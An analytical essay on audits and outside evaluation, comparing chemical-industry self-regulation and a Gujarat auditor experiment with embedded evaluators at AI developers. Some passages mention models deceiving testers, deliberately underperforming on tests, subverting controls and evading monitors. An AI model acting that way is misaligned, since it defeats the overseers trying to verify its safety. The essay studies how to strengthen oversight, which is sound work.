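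This is some of the best evidence that a public commitment can replace the work it describes. It depends on the assumption, which nobody can fully test, that the other companies' characteristics affected a plant's pollution only through its owner's decision to join.

*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, estimates that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about two-thirds. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If that explains the difference, voluntary AI programmes can be expected to do most to prevent failures that hurt the developer, such as an outage or a leak of customers' data, and least to prevent harm to strangers.

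In the 2000s the association began requiring its members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The two pollution studies cover the years before that, so they aren't evidence against the certified programme. Measuring what certification added is hard because the association changed its other requirements around the same time. The auditor certifies that a company has procedures for setting targets, training staff and correcting faults, but a plant can have all of these and still pollute heavily.

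The evidence is better for a similar certificate, ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that Responsible Care members can combine with the program's own certificate. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified American plants reduced their toxic emissions more than uncertified ones. But the certified plants had chosen to seek the certificate, and statistical adjustments may not have removed every other difference between the two groups.

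### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to have environmental audits since the 1990s. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules:

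1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Technical staff revisited some plants without warning and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, were over the legal limit. When the researchers' staff took measurements, 59 per cent were over the limit. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below it, which suggests the auditors had made them up or adjusted them.

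Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

The plants then polluted less. Emissions fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the other group, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Honest reports changed plants' conduct because the regulator was likely to act on them. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear because the regulator tended to reserve severe penalties for extreme violations.

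The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't say how much of the effect came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal. If inspectors recheck one reading in five and an auditor falsifies ten, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the false readings will be rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### What an AI auditor would need to see

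Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more information isn't enough to give outsiders well-founded trust in AI developers. Many relevant facts are confidential, often for good reasons, and take expertise to interpret. A reader of a published evaluation usually can't tell exactly how the developer ran it, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

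They expect the problem to get worse. Developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where outsiders can't test them. They may publish less about safeguards as more criminals and governments try to defeat them. Systems of many interacting models will be harder to understand from their final output, and more capable models may deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on tests.

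Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to interview staff and examine evidence such as model internals, the training process, how a company divides its computing power and the records of its decisions. How much auditors see should depend on how confident they need to be. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Status in January 2026 |
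|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and the company's risks as a whole, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
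| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its weapons filters run on all its traffic. At the first level, an auditor might send forbidden requests to the public model and read the company's account of the filters. Those checks wouldn't have caught the gap at Anthropic, where the filters were on for customers but off for contractors. At the second level, the auditor could ask for a list of every place the model runs and question the engineers who maintain the filters. At the fourth level, the auditor wouldn't have to trust that the list was complete.

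An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

The paper cites cases in which British and American government institutes tested models before release and found problems, which the developers then fixed. This is stronger evidence than a promise to cooperate, though it doesn't show how many problems the testers missed. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would carry out audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have experience of the work but also an interest in the demand for it.

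### Reviewers inside the companies

Until 2026, most outside checks of AI developers were short. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and tested some models before release. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

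Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught it. Some risks depend more on the company than on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

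Six days later Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said it would fund the work directly, but that governments or a shared pool should pay in the long run, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The same day, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears not to meet that condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two became partners in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

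METR's arrangement with Anthropic goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team's six members have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public, but it can't reveal the redacted material.

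Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was in that tier when it began reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. If Anthropic refused permission, the public might never learn what SecureBio thought of the chapter.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In September it published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One was that a developer should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. That is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but it could also delay news the public needs.

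In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That fear would matter whichever account is right, because evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look.

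In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ a good deal:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its rules on interviews. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
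- Transluce planned to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
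- Goodfire will examine the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, a safety research group, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

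So OpenAI hasn't yet carried out Altman's promise, and a headline about "embedded assessors" may give it credit for something it hasn't done. But it has let outsiders examine unreleased models and training records, though no law required it to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly what Apollo couldn't assess as essential to the arrangement, so readers of its report should at least be able to tell whether Apollo found no problems or couldn't check everything.

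### Who picks and pays

Compared with Gujarat, AI developers have changed who pays more than they have changed who chooses.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, experiment | Chance | A central fund |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds |
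| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce, with computing and equipment from OpenAI |
| White House accord | The company | Not settled |

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so it doesn't have to fear losing a fee as the Gujarati auditor did. But it could still lose the access it needs for its work. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. His comparison with banks is useful because a bank can't remove its supervisors. A month after he wrote, Anthropic published METR's terms, which partly answer his complaint about what METR can publish but not his complaint about its authority.

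In its February review, METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported a claim of very low risk, which is evidence that METR won't simply approve what it reads. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. A company that wanted a compliant reviewer would probably have chosen a different one.

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't change the incentives much. Its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary and each company makes its own arrangements. OpenAI has presented its four agreements as part of keeping this pledge, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The pledge is easier to keep than a promise of employee-like access, since almost any contract with an outside evaluator would satisfy it.

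A law can make audits compulsory. Illinois will require them from 2028, so a developer there will no longer be able to avoid one by declining to sign anything. If developers hire and pay their own auditors, as companies normally do for their accounts, Illinois will have something close to Gujarat's ordinary system and will need somebody to recheck the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues suggest creating a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies.

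Gujarat's random assignment would be harder to copy. The state had many audit firms that could all measure smoke, but only a handful of groups can investigate a frontier model, and some are better at biology and others at interpreting a model's internal workings. A common fund would be easier to copy. Governments or developers could pay into it, and an outside body could choose the evaluator for each job.

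### Whether there is anything precise enough to audit

The auditor in Gujarat had a number to report and a legal limit to compare it with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI has reached that stage, at least for the risk of losing control of a model. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues that companies' claims about this risk are too general to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to escape control, and a developer may just have trained its models to do well on the available tests.

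She thinks outsiders should spend less time verifying claims and more time producing evidence. They would form a hypothesis, look for ways to test it inside the company, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Readers could then judge the conclusion for themselves, and other developers could copy what worked. Publishing the evidence, rather than just a verdict, would also expose a weak or overly friendly evaluator.

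Her objection applies to some claims more than others. An auditor can establish whether filters run on all traffic or whether a company met a deadline, but a claim like "Our models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" is harder to establish. OpenAI has given Apollo four fairly definite claims to assess, including that its models haven't attempted to subvert controls during internal use. One clear case would disprove that claim, but Apollo couldn't confirm it just by finding none, because the monitors may have missed some.

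The publication restrictions are a bigger obstacle to what Cotra wants. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model is deceptive, it can tell OpenAI's board committee but can't publish the result. The committee may act on the finding, but outside scientists and rival developers won't learn of it.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also investigated the Hugging Face attack, worries about what companies would give auditors to check. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he compares safety cases with risk reports. A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough. A risk report, as he defines it, collects the important evidence for and against that conclusion, including incidents, broken commitments, employee interviews and questions nobody can yet answer.

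He prefers risk reports because people who have to argue that a model is safe tend to look for reasons why it is. The company would probably go ahead even if it couldn't make a good case, so its researchers would be under pressure to produce a bad one. He also expects little from checking compliance with existing safety policies, which he considers extremely weak and vague.

Greenblatt also gives the argument against his view. On this argument, developers should have to show that their models are safe, because they can avoid looking for evidence that the models are unsafe. If the document is only a collection of evidence, readers will take a thin report as good news ("no compelling evidence of risk"), whereas in a safety case they will take the same lack of evidence as a reason to stop ("the company can't show that this is safe").

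He agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to act. As a compromise, he proposes that the company include its safety case in the risk report, where outsiders can criticise it, and admit when it can no longer make a convincing one. This seems right as long as no regulator can stop a release over a bad argument. If one could, a failed safety case would have consequences, and his main objection would be much weaker.

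In Greenblatt's scheme, reviewers with no financial stake would read the unredacted report, ask for missing information and comment publicly on whether the redactions hid anything important. He doesn't think outsiders are obviously better than a good internal safety team. With outsiders involved, a company might even share less information among its own staff, for fear that it would end up in the report. But the public can object if a company refuses a named outside reviewer, whereas people may never learn who sat on an internal team.

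The accounting scholar Michael Power made a more general objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't examine an activity directly, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then puts effort into keeping records that an auditor can inspect, and the audit reassures people whether or not the activity has improved. Power called such audits "rituals of verification".

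Certification of a chemical company's management system is open to this criticism, and so were Gujarat's ordinary audits, which produced completed forms but didn't reduce air pollution. The experiment shows that audits can become more than a ritual. But it worked by repeating a physical measurement, and there is no equivalent for checking a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its makers. AI audits will probably be most useful for checking claims about things people can count or test directly, and Power's warning applies most strongly to the rest.

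### Trust but verify

California's policy combines company disclosure with outside checks, an approach that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They recommended that developers publish more and that the state protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, so that others could test what developers published. SB 53 followed later that year, but it doesn't require an audit.

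Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the approach in *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that because AI changes so fast, an early rule may lock in the wrong safeguards, while waiting for certainty leaves people exposed. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then verify the claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

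On this view, publication is a step towards regulation, whereas the worry is that documents replace it. New York and Illinois provide some support for this view, since both have passed similar laws and Illinois has added the audits. But the argument depends on the verification happening. Singer and colleagues concede that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. In the law's first year, the state had the companies' documents but not yet much ability to check them.

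Staffing may be the hardest part of outside checking. Few people can judge a developer's evidence, and they move between the companies and those who check them. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined the California office that receives developers' confidential reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, but a long one would leave auditors short of staff.
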